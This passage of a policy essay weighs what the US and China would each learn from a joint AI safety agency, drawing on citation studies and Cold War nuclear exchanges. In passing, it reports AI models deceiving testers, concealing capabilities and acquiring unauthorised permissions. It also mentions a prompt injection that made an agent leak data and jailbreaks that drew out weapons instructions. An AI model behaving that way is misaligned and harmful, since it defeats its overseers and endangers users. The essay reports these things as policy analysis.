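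Technical standards are the most open part of the system, because the committees that write them want companies to read them. TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It describes models that acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and conceal what they can do. American laboratories' safety policies describe similar risks. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page report on agents that maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. An American official can learn from documents like these what Chinese experts fear and what they may soon require.

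The documents can also show what the state considers less urgent. According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of a very advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law, it added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. SemiAnalysis says that the September framework places no mandatory duties on developers whose models reach a given level of ability, and that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users.

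Officials and researchers can share much more when a problem is already public. In early 2026 many people in China began using OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI agent operate a user's computer. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had security risks. In March the national cyber emergency team described how attackers could hide instructions in a web page to make the agent leak data. CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw in the software and published a patch, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking whether an installation was secure. OpenClaw users in the United States could benefit from all of this without any agreement between governments.

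Even a committee's membership can be informative. Zhou's vice-chairs at the TC260 working group come from the cyber emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for testing information security. Western delegates to a joint agency might well meet some of these people, and would then be talking to the police and the security services as well as to scientists. By contrast, little was public at first about the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's self-described counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted four months after the association's launch in February 2025.

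### How seriously do Chinese developers take safety?

Sceptics question how much this activity matters. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports scientific dialogue about catastrophic risks but objects to talk of a consensus between the two countries. It argues that the Communist Party wants AI as a source of national strength, and that this limits what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It also argues that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A standard that tells companies to prevent harmful output may cover political criticism as well as bomb recipes, so a count of Chinese safety rules can exaggerate how much the two sides have in common.

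Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave its writers accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm. The writers used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, and it took about five minutes. When they tried one of the same prompts on OpenAI's service, the company closed their accounts. They asked how a country with so many AI rules could trail one with so few on something so basic.

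Part of the answer may be that the rules cover political content more strictly than weapons. Another part is that open-weight models are hard to protect, although this test used DeepSeek's own website, where the company's filters were presumably running. The writers also cite DeepSeek's technical papers, which put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of rivals, so the sceptics' case rests partly on something DeepSeek chose to publish. The tests are from 2025, and Concordia's November assessment found that DeepSeek's safeguards had improved substantially, though determined attackers still got past many of them.

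Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously. In September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on American laboratories to pace frontier AI development, China Daily dismissed the call as a "self-serving bid for profit". In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer argues that this response was less dismissive than it looked, given how much AI regulation Beijing is planning. In her view, China rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

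The papers, standards and tests support her on the main point. Chinese scientists and officials are studying the same dangers as their Western colleagues, and some of them publish results that embarrass Chinese companies. On the available evidence, the China Media Project is right about the companies. They publish no safety results for most of their releases, and outsiders who attack Chinese models often succeed.

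Schaefer is less hopeful about what would happen after a serious accident. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects it to close itself off rather than share what happened. The company would still have to report the accident to the Chinese authorities, but Beijing would then decide whether to tell anyone abroad. A joint agency would help only if its rules, or Beijing's interests, gave officials a reason to pass the report on.

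## Which side makes better use of what the other publishes?

A published paper helps only the people who can find it, understand it and use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) called this ability "absorptive capacity" and argued that a company's capacity depends mainly on what it already knows. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up a second programming language much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, companies that do their own research are better at using other people's.

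By this standard, the United States and China should each be able to understand almost anything the other publishes about AI. But Cohen and Levinthal also thought that people need a shared language and need to know who is working on what. Some organisations rely on a gatekeeper, who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues. Concordia does this with Chinese safety research for English-speaking readers. Cohen and Levinthal warned that a few gatekeepers are not enough when a field changes quickly and nobody can predict who will need a particular finding. In such a field, which AI probably is, it is better for many people to read outside work themselves.

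Cohen and Levinthal wrote about companies, but a country's absorptive capacity can vary widely between institutions. Engineers at an American AI company might read every DeepSeek paper while officials in Washington never read a Chinese technical standard.

### China's system for collecting foreign science

In a 2021 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang used publicly available Chinese documents to describe how the Chinese state follows foreign research. The system is based on statutes dating to 1958 and supported China's development of nuclear weapons. About 100,000 people work in it, including collectors of open sources, analysts and field operatives. They belong to separate organisations at every level of government, and their profession has more than a dozen journals.

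Hannas and Chang argue that China turns to open sources first, whereas American intelligence agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. They suggest that language may be part of the reason, because the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence".

According to *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021), China has science and technology diplomats in embassies and consulates across 52 countries. They track local breakthroughs and look for investments that would suit Chinese companies.

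The size of the workforce is uncertain. Dewey Murdick, also of CSET, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it had more than 60,000 collectors and analysts. The two estimates may be compatible, since the larger one also includes field operatives.

Neither figure measures how much China has learned. The collectors cover all of science and technology, and we don't know how many of them follow AI, let alone AI safety. Murdick told the senators that they had facilitated China's rapid rise in science, but China was also spending far more on research and sending many more students abroad. A scientist in Beijing who reads English can also download an American AI paper the day it appears, without state help. The collectors probably matter more to officials, and to companies looking for material that is harder to find.

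Reading published research is also legal, unlike the theft that many American critics fear. In CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, Hannas calls gathering open-source material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort to acquire foreign science.

### Who reads Chinese science for the West?

CSET describes the American counterpart as "much smaller", but its summary gives neither a headcount nor the number of American specialists who read Chinese technical sources. Murdick said that, to his knowledge, no part of the US government had developed a scalable answer to China's approach. CSET recommended a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology, and two years later CSET's *The PRC's Efforts Abroad* (2023) still urged Washington to prioritise this work. CSET does such analysis itself, so it has some interest in saying that the country needs more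 of it.

Americans outside the government have lost a source of translated foreign news and broadcasts, which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service produced for decades. The service became the Open Source Center, and Cheng (2020) writes in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that people can now read its material only on government-approved computers. He concludes that there is no longer a single good source of open information about China.

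None of this would matter much if American scientists followed Chinese research themselves. Citations are the best available evidence of whether they do.

### How American chemists cite Chinese papers

The most careful study is about chemistry, where China is particularly strong. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, asked whether Americans cite Chinese papers less often than equally good papers from other countries. They began with 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of whom worked in China. They then matched papers by chemists in China with papers from other countries that appeared in the same journal in the same year and had similar numbers of authors and of citations from outside the United States. This left 6,905 Chinese papers and 9,287 others.

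Next, Qiu and colleagues used software to find later American papers on closely related topics, which gave them 188,753 pairs in which the American paper could have cited the earlier one. It did so in 3.2% of pairs. The rate was about 0.9 percentage points, or 28%, lower when the earlier paper was Chinese. There was no significant penalty for any other leading country in chemistry, and Americans cited Swiss and German papers more often than expected. American patents also cited the Chinese papers 30 to 42% less often than they cited the matched papers, depending on the method.

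A low citation rate can mean that the papers are poor, that readers don't understand the language, or that they overlook good work. Qiu and colleagues tried to tell these apart:

- **Quality:** Matching should remove most of the difference in quality, though some may remain that the researchers could not measure. Scandals over retracted papers did not explain the gap either.
- **Language:** The papers were in English-language journals. Chemists based in English-speaking countries received no more American citations than others.
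- **Neglect:** The penalty was less than half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States. American authors with Chinese names cited Chinese papers about as often as papers from other countries.

Qiu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Americans are less aware of Chinese work, because chemists in China have fewer contacts who might mention their work to Americans. Ethnic prejudice seems unlikely, since researchers with Chinese names who worked outside China suffered no penalty. They could not rule out hostility towards China's political institutions, and they found no sign that the gap was closing.

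Qiu and colleagues' main result covers only the American papers that the software counted as closely related to the matched papers they cited, about 14% of those that cited them. They excluded the rest to avoid counting citations that authors add out of politeness or to please a referee. They also warn against applying their results to other sciences. AI researchers post most of their work online for free, often before any journal has reviewed it, so they may find Chinese papers more easily than chemists do.

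### Citations between American and Chinese AI researchers

American and Chinese AI researchers seem to overlook each other's work. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) studied papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received only 9% of American citations, while American papers made up 60% and received 34% of Chinese citations. Both countries therefore cited each other less than their shares of the papers would suggest, and the shortfall was proportionally larger in American citations of Chinese papers.

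This comparison probably exaggerates American neglect, because researchers cite many older papers and China published much less AI research in the past. Zhao and colleagues also had to discard 43% of the conference papers because they lacked information about the authors. They then removed papers from the laboratories of multinational companies such as Google and Alibaba, along with papers whose authors came from more than one region. Only 1,792 of 9,460 papers remained, and the study provides little evidence about the companies that build frontier models.

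Some of the divide comes from different interests. Many Chinese researchers work on tracking people and objects through video, which North American researchers have tended to avoid because of concerns about the misuse of biometric data. Duke University withdrew a dataset for this kind of work because the students in it had not agreed to be filmed, but researchers in China went on using it. Zhao and colleagues say we cannot know whether the objection would have persuaded the Chinese researchers, because American researchers never discussed it with them.

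Quality may explain more of the gap in AI than it does in chemistry. CSET notes that some observers think China produces many AI papers but few original ideas, although recent analyses have found Chinese papers increasingly influential. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) covers more than five million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. In that dataset, American papers averaged about 5.4 citations in their first two years and Chinese papers about 2.3. The United States produced 44% of the most cited 1% of papers and China 11%, though China's share was growing. These figures can't show how much of the gap is due to quality, because a good paper that Americans fail to notice also ends up with fewer citations.

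The divide between American and Chinese AI research has also widened. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) uses almost two million AI papers to compare how often countries cite each other and write papers together with how often they would by chance, given how active each country is. The United States and China did both less than expected, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021 even though the raw numbers rose. British researchers moved closer to the United States and away from China. The study combines citations in both directions, so it does not show which side makes more use of the other's work.

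Chinese researchers are sometimes accused of mostly citing each other. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that Chinese AI papers received at most half of their citations from abroad, while American papers received more than half. But a country that publishes more papers will receive a larger share of its citations from its own researchers even if everyone cites papers at random. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) adjusted for this using about 45 million papers from all sciences. Researchers in every country studied, including China, cited domestic work more than chance would predict, but the Chinese preference had been weakening for about fifteen years. An independent replication would be useful, since two of the three researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese state helped fund the study.

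Patents give a better idea of who relies on whom. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, used this measure for Chinese patents:

**reliance on the US = (citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)**

A value of 1 means that Chinese inventors cite both countries' patents at the same rate relative to the number of patents each country has. Suppose Chinese AI patents cite American and Chinese patents equally often, but there are twice as many American patents. The value is then 0.5, which means Chinese inventors favour Chinese patents.

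Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors depend more on American knowledge than American AI inventors depend on Chinese knowledge. They found that Chinese AI patents relied on American patents more than non-AI Chinese patents did, while American AI patents relied on Chinese patents less than non-AI American patents did. The imbalance was largest in areas that depend on algorithms and data and smaller in hardware.

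This could be partly because Americans patented AI inventions earlier and had more inventions worth citing. American inventors may also leave out Chinese sources they have used. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that American and Chinese researchers engaged with Chinese open models at similar rates in their papers, but that American patents almost never mentioned these models. They suspect that legal reviews and caution about China keep the models' names out of patents.

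China probably makes better use of American AI research than the United States makes of Chinese research, and the critics are right to that extent. But refusing to join an agency would not remove this advantage. The West could narrow it by reading more Chinese work, which requires no agreement with Beijing.

### Papers written together

Researchers who write a paper together can learn things that neither would have found in the other's publications. Stanford HAI has reported that AI collaboration between the United States and China grew far more than collaboration between any other two countries. Joint papers were still relatively rare in the data AlShebli and colleagues studied, but they received more citations in their first two years than similar papers that each country produced without the other.

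This does not show that working together made the papers better. Scientists with good ideas and strong reputations attract partners abroad more easily, and their papers might have done well anyway. AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists in China who had moved there from the United States were more experienced and more highly cited than those who had not. They were also about 20 times as likely to write papers with Americans, even compared with peers of similar age and record. Matching can adjust for recorded differences, such as past citations, but not for unrecorded ones, such as the quality of a researcher's unpublished ideas.

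The citations also cannot show who gained more from a joint paper, because both countries share the credit. One author may have learned a new method while the other only supplied data. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* instead removed joint papers from each country's total and found that China's partners lost a larger share of their output than China did. But this measures how many papers a country would lose, and researchers may learn more from one joint paper than from ten others.

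Scientists who move between the countries matter too. Most AI scientists who move to China come from the United States, and most who move to the United States come from China. AlShebli and colleagues found that, among those who moved to China, the rate of collaboration with Americans gradually fell from 57% just after the move to about 36% a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, the rate of collaboration with colleagues in China rose from 45% to 51%.

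Chinese-born scientists in America account for a large part of the West's ability to learn from China, because they can read Chinese and know people who can tell them which papers are worth reading. The same contacts also help China learn from America, which is one reason Washington has been suspicious of these scientists. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department investigated Chinese researchers in America under its China Initiative. AlShebli and colleagues cite a study that found a marked fall in joint work in the life sciences after such investigations. The investigations may have prevented some theft, but they probably also made it harder for Americans to learn from Chinese science.

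### Language and closed databases

Language is less of a barrier in technical AI research than in policy. Most Chinese papers on arXiv, a free online archive where AI researchers post their work, are in English. But Chinese policy papers and technical standards are often available only in Chinese. An American official who wants to know what a Chinese regulator expects of developers may need a translator, while a Chinese official can usually find a colleague who reads English.

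People who rely on English-language sources can miss a great deal. In 2021 CSET and the company Amplyfi used machine learning to search Chinese-language websites for companies working on AI. Most of the companies they found were not labeled or described as AI companies in two high-quality commercial databases.

Some Chinese material has also become harder to get. Since 2023 China has restricted foreign access to some academic and corporate databases, including parts of CNKI, the country's largest online collection of papers and theses. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours scientific engagement with China, says strict data rules and political controls make foreign researchers hesitant to commit fully to working there. The database restrictions matter less for AI papers that anyone can download from arXiv than for someone trying to find out who owns a Chinese AI company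 or read an unpublished thesis.

Machine translation should make Chinese documents much easier to read, but there is little evidence yet of how much it has changed what Western researchers use. The data on American and Chinese citations in AI papers mostly end in 2021, before ChatGPT and similar tools made good translation cheap and common. The chemistry study gives some reason to doubt that translation will make a large difference, since Americans overlooked Chinese papers that were already in English. Translation helps people read documents they have found, but American researchers may more often need help learning that the documents exist.

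## Who gained from earlier scientific exchanges with rivals?

Americans have exchanged science with rival powers since the 1950s, and domestic critics have often complained that the rival gained more. Two of these complaints led to official inquiries, whose records describe what people learned from working together, which citation counts cannot measure.

### Soviet scientists in American universities

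The US National Academy of Sciences and its Soviet counterpart began exchanging researchers in 1959. The terms were equal on paper, since each academy sent visitors for the same total time. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the exchange reached 167 person-months a year in each direction in the mid-1970s. It then fell to 50 in the early 1980s because its American sponsor, the National Science Foundation, had less money.

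Even when both sides spent equal time abroad, one could learn more by visiting the stronger laboratory. Americans seem to have worried about this early on. In a 1963 poll cited in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, 69% approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34% favoured exchanging scientists and engineers. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* later complained that the exchanges were one-sided. It called for exhaustive risk assessments before any new scientific exchange, though it said American specialists on the Soviet Union benefited from seeing the country for themselves.

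The two governments also signed broader agreements in the early 1970s, which Americans were assessing by 1977. The National Academy of Sciences' *Review of the US/USSR agreement on cooperation* (1977) was one such assessment. Another, on joint ocean research, printed by the Congressional Research Service (1977), found that Americans had started most of the projects. Although the Americans had the better science, the assessment warned that they might be slow to take up a dramatic new Soviet proposal, because they would first have to recruit interested researchers and get proposals through funding agencies.

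The most thorough attempt to measure Soviet gains was the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which appeared when officials in Washington were considering tighter controls on open research. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel that wrote it. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the panel secret briefings, and six members received more detailed ones.

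The panel divided a technology loss into four steps. A rival tries to get information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. The panel found plenty of evidence that the Soviets tried to get information, and that they employed tens of thousands of people to sift unclassified material from around the world. It found much less evidence about the last two steps, which mattered most.

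Intelligence officials told Congress that Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology that Moscow acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. Only "a small percentage" came from contacts with scientists and students. A National Academies panel described the known abuses by visiting scientists, such as straying outside an agreed field and spending too long in the library on unrelated subjects. One or two visitors did something clearly illegal. No American intelligence agency could give the panel specific evidence that information from universities had damaged national security.

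That is good evidence against the claim that open science armed the Soviet Union, but it is not conclusive. The government committee responsible for studying such losses had started that role only in late 1981, and the panel called the evidence incomplete and anecdotal. The panel's members also came largely from universities, which had much to lose from new controls.

The panel agreed with critics that more scientific information went to the Soviet Union than came back, but it attributed the imbalance to American science being more advanced. It doubted that the Soviet military could benefit much from the information in the near term. In return, Americans gained access to Soviet science in many important areas and learned how Soviet institutions and society worked.

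The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill that people gain from long experience in research and that papers seldom describe. A Soviet scientist could read about an American experiment at home in Moscow, but might have to spend months in the laboratory to learn how to make it work. This distinction matters for a joint agency because its staff would work side by side.

In the end, the panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of four conditions:

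- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

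In 1985 President Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to use classification where national security required control.

Politics and money both interrupted the academy exchanges. In 1980, after Soviet authorities sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile, the American academy's council voted to suspend exchanges, which *Nature* covered in *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*. The academies later resumed work under a two-year pact and then signed a five-year one during Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Mervis reports in *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets* that American officials hoped the new pact would be more productive than its nearly identical predecessor.

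### Nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s

China's exchange with the American nuclear weapons laboratories involved far more sensitive work. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives the fullest account of it. He helped create the programme and regrets its end, so he is not neutral, but he reports several things that weaken his case.

China was more open than the United States about test site visits in the early nuclear contacts, which began long before there was a formal programme. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Harold Agnew, who had led Los Alamos until 1979, visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, in 1982. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. Five more Americans visited in 1990. Three of them were associated with foreign intelligence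 analysis, and their hosts knew that only the other two were full-time weapons scientists. When Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy refused.

In July 1994, the State Department approved a formal programme linking Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) sets out the terms. The work began with arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Both sides had to contribute, and no American money went to China. Officials from six American government bodies oversaw the programme.

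In the main project, the two sides demonstrated near Beijing in mid-1998 how to protect and track nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the building, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. In another project, the two sides compared computer models of how material spreads through the atmosphere, which can help inspectors trace a nuclear test.

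China also turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly studying the tremors from mining, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. China's Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run the country's tests, declined because it feared outsiders could use the information to work out how powerful past explosions had been. Khrushchev had raised a similar objection to Open Skies.

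The fear was reasonable because, although seismometers in other countries can record an underground explosion, analysts need to know about the surrounding rock and the tunnel's depth to estimate its power accurately. The American Foreign Service Association says that what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels later improved American estimates.

Americans also learned about the weapons and the people who made them. From their visits and conversations, Hecker and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China had built its warheads mainly for reliability and protected them through strict procedures. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear blast if the explosive accidentally detonates at any single point. Hecker's October 1994 visit gave Americans more insight into the Chinese weapons establishment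 than ever before. But his hosts did not tell him everything. China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, and he did not know about it at the time.

Chinese scientists learned how to secure nuclear material, but Hecker thinks the more lasting lesson was how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes. He believes this interested them more than particular weapons did. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with large research facilities and its own graduate school. Hecker does not credit the formal programme with this, since Chinese scientists had many other opportunities to study American institutions. Still, his account gives critics of exchange a better argument than most of their own, which is that officials can't easily stop visitors from noticing how a good laboratory works, even if they keep warhead designs out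 of the meeting.

### The Cox Committee and its critics

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate transfers of missile and space technology to China. The committee later turned to the nuclear laboratories. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Cox Report*, the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats all approved the classified report, and a public version followed on 25 May 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* summarises the report's main charge, that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

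The committee's separate charge about the exchanges, quoted in Di Capua's *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999), was that senior Chinese managers had visited the laboratories to collect intelligence, and that the visits helped China find American weapons scientists to target. The committee also said that Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims and progress. But it acknowledged that the US government had never made a definite assessment of the risks and benefits of such exchanges, so the committee had no measure of who had gained more.

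Di Capua, a Livermore scientist, replied that everyone involved had recognised the risk of espionage from the start, and that the committee did not discuss the steps they took to control it. In the abstract of *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), his laboratory made the same point and called the programme's suspension a setback because the benefits were only beginning.

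Some of the criticism came from the committee itself. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) reported that Norm Dicks, one of its Democrats, had called the report a "worst case assessment". Another member wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that some of the report's statements "will not stand scrutiny", partly because of haste. *The Cox Committee Report*, a longer critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, found errors of fact and unwarranted conclusions. Di Capua contributed to it, so it was not an entirely independent review of the exchanges.

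Even so, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified American weapons information by spying, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. On this point the panel and the House Select Committee (1999) were closer than the public argument suggested. The committee had judged that China would struggle to build an exact replica of the W-88, the most advanced warhead in question, but could use elements of the design in its own weapons.

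Evidence of espionage, however, does not prove that the exchanges leaked, because the two were separate channels. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American employee of Los Alamos, came under suspicion, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The Jeremiah panel asked for a separate assessment of what both countries gained from laboratory contacts, including possible benefits for safety. Hecker says the government and Congress ignored the panel's advice to keep such contacts.

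China then cut off contact with the laboratories. In 2003 and 2004 both sides wanted to resume, but the Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". American officials could agree to "legal" but, according to Hecker, not to "mutually beneficial", because the Cox report had persuaded too many people in Washington that the cooperation could not have benefited both sides. The laboratories' direct cooperation with China's weapons scientists never recovered.

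Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear agencies did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Meanwhile, Chinese weapons scientists continued to work with their Russian counterparts, mostly on the science behind the weapons and much less on securing them. When the exchange ended, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about China's weapons complex, but China still had a foreign partner.

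American help with export controls in the 1990s may have later hurt the United States. In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons experts help governments decide which exports to control, and 18 Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says China set up its export control system in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical help. China now uses that system to threaten restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

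### The science agreement, renewed in 2024

The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in January 1979, the month they established diplomatic relations. It gives government agencies a framework for joint research. Perhaps its best-known result is a study of about 250,000 Chinese women in the 1990s, which showed that taking folic acid before and during early pregnancy prevents many cases of spina bifida and similar birth defects. Doctors in both countries could use the finding without loss to either country.

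By 2023 several Republicans in Congress wanted to let the U.S.-China science and technology agreement expire, arguing that joint research could help China's military. Others complained that American scientists could not get enough Chinese data in return. The two governments extended the agreement twice, for six months each time, then let it lapse in August 2024.

On 13 December 2024 the United States and China signed an amended version of their science and technology agreement that runs for five years. The State Department said it contained stronger provisions on transparency and reciprocal access to data, and new protections for researchers' safety. The agreement covers only basic research and does not support the development of critical and emerging technologies. AI is on the US government's list of such technologies, so a joint AI agency would probably need a separate agreement.

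The data provisions address a complaint that officials can check. If China promises a set of weather records, an American agency can see whether they arrive and are complete. The agency would find it much harder to tell how much Chinese scientists learned from the American records, and equal access would not make the two countries learn equally.

### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

An exchange can also benefit the giver even if it receives nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

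Only the Soviet Union gained technical knowledge. But an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so making one less likely was in the United States' interest too. Nobody can measure this benefit directly, because we cannot know how many accidents or rogue launches the locks prevented.

The United States was less willing to help China. During Agnew's visit to Lop Nur, Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and he took the request home. Hecker says that Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had already helped China with the locks. If they were right, the refusal may have delayed a safer Chinese arsenal without giving the United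 States much in return.

RAND attributes part of the difference to earlier relationships. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before, but the lack of earlier contact with China and Pakistan made it harder to help them, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that with better locks, Pakistan would feel safe keeping its weapons closer to launch, which could raise the overall risk. RAND has a similar worry about AI safety methods.

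The Pakistani case shows that a country sharing technology has to consider how the recipient will behave afterwards. But the objection was that the locks might make the world more dangerous, not that Pakistan would learn more than the United States.

### How AI differs

The United States had a much larger lead over China in nuclear weapons than it has in AI. It had carried out 1,054 tests to China's roughly 45, so Hecker expected China to learn more from any renewed cooperation. Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months, and Western developers already use Chinese training methods. AI research arguably meets the first two of the Corson panel's conditions for restriction, and some of it meets the third. But much of it fails the fourth, because the United States is not its only source.

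Nuclear scientists could also separate safety from performance more easily than AI researchers can. A team could install alarms around a plutonium vault without discussing how to build a warhead, but an AI tester who explains how a model broke into a network may also have to describe the attack.

AI also develops much faster. The laboratory programme held its main demonstration four years after the State Department's approval. If an AI agency took that long to compare tests of a new model, the model would be obsolete before the agency finished.

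The most important difference is who holds the knowledge. The US government owned the weapons laboratories and could decide what their scientists discussed, whom they met and which buildings a visitor saw. In AI, companies hold most of the valuable unpublished knowledge. An American official cannot offer China the details of an OpenAI safety test unless OpenAI has shared them.

Companies also run their own exchanges, and Bucknall and colleagues find that academics and companies have cooperated on AI much more than governments have. Their best example is Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks, and developers around the world adopted it. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. An American company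 paid for the work and could use the results, while China gained experienced researchers and a future competitor to American developers. The two governments did not have to negotiate how much each side would learn.

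## Who would learn more in a joint agency?

Members of a joint agency would exchange things like tests, scores and accident reports, and a side may learn more than the other from some of these and less from others. China would probably learn more about how to test powerful models and make them safe, because American developers lead in both. The West would probably learn more about what goes wrong in Chinese companies and how Chinese officials deal with it, because so little of that is public.

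The table compares six items. Entries marked (E) rest on published evidence, and those marked (J) rest on judgement. Every entry about who would learn more is a judgement, because nobody has run such an agency. Where an addition is marked (E), the material is known to exist, but the Chinese or US government might still refuse to share it.

| Item | What each side already publishes | What an agency would add | Who would learn more | Risk of capability spillover |
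|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Both publish papers and benchmarks, but Western companies rarely release the code and prompts behind their own tests (E) | Working tests, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model (J) | China (J) | Moderate, and highest for cyber and biological tests (J) |
| Evaluation results | OpenAI and Anthropic publish results for their main models, Chinese developers for few of their releases (E) | Results for early versions and unreleased models (J) | Unclear; the West, if Chinese developers test much more than they publish (J) | Low (J) |
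| Incident reports | American companies publish some serious cases, often months later; Chinese companies report to the state (E) | Chinese reports in government files (E), and near misses on both sides (J) | The West (J) | Low, unless a report describes an attack in detail (J) |
| Safeguards and training methods for safety | Both publish general methods and keep many of the details (E) | Attacks that got through, and how developers fixed them (J) | China (J) | High for training methods, low for filters outside the model (J) |
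| Security practices | General standards, but not how a developer guards its own weights (J) | Common standards, if members keep their actual defences secret (J) | Neither by much (J) | Low, but details could help thieves (J) |
| Regulatory experience | Both publish rules and standards, though many of the Chinese ones are only in Chinese (E) | How the rules work in practice, including companies' unpublished filings (E) | The West (J) | Low (J) |

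Counting the rows would be misleading, because one good cyber test may be worth more than many regulatory filings. China's likely gains fall in the two rows with the most spillover, while the West's likely gains would hardly help anyone build a better model. This gives critics of exchange a stronger case than their argument about openness does.

### How safety knowledge becomes capability

RAND's examples of spillover work in different ways, and some are easier to prevent than others.

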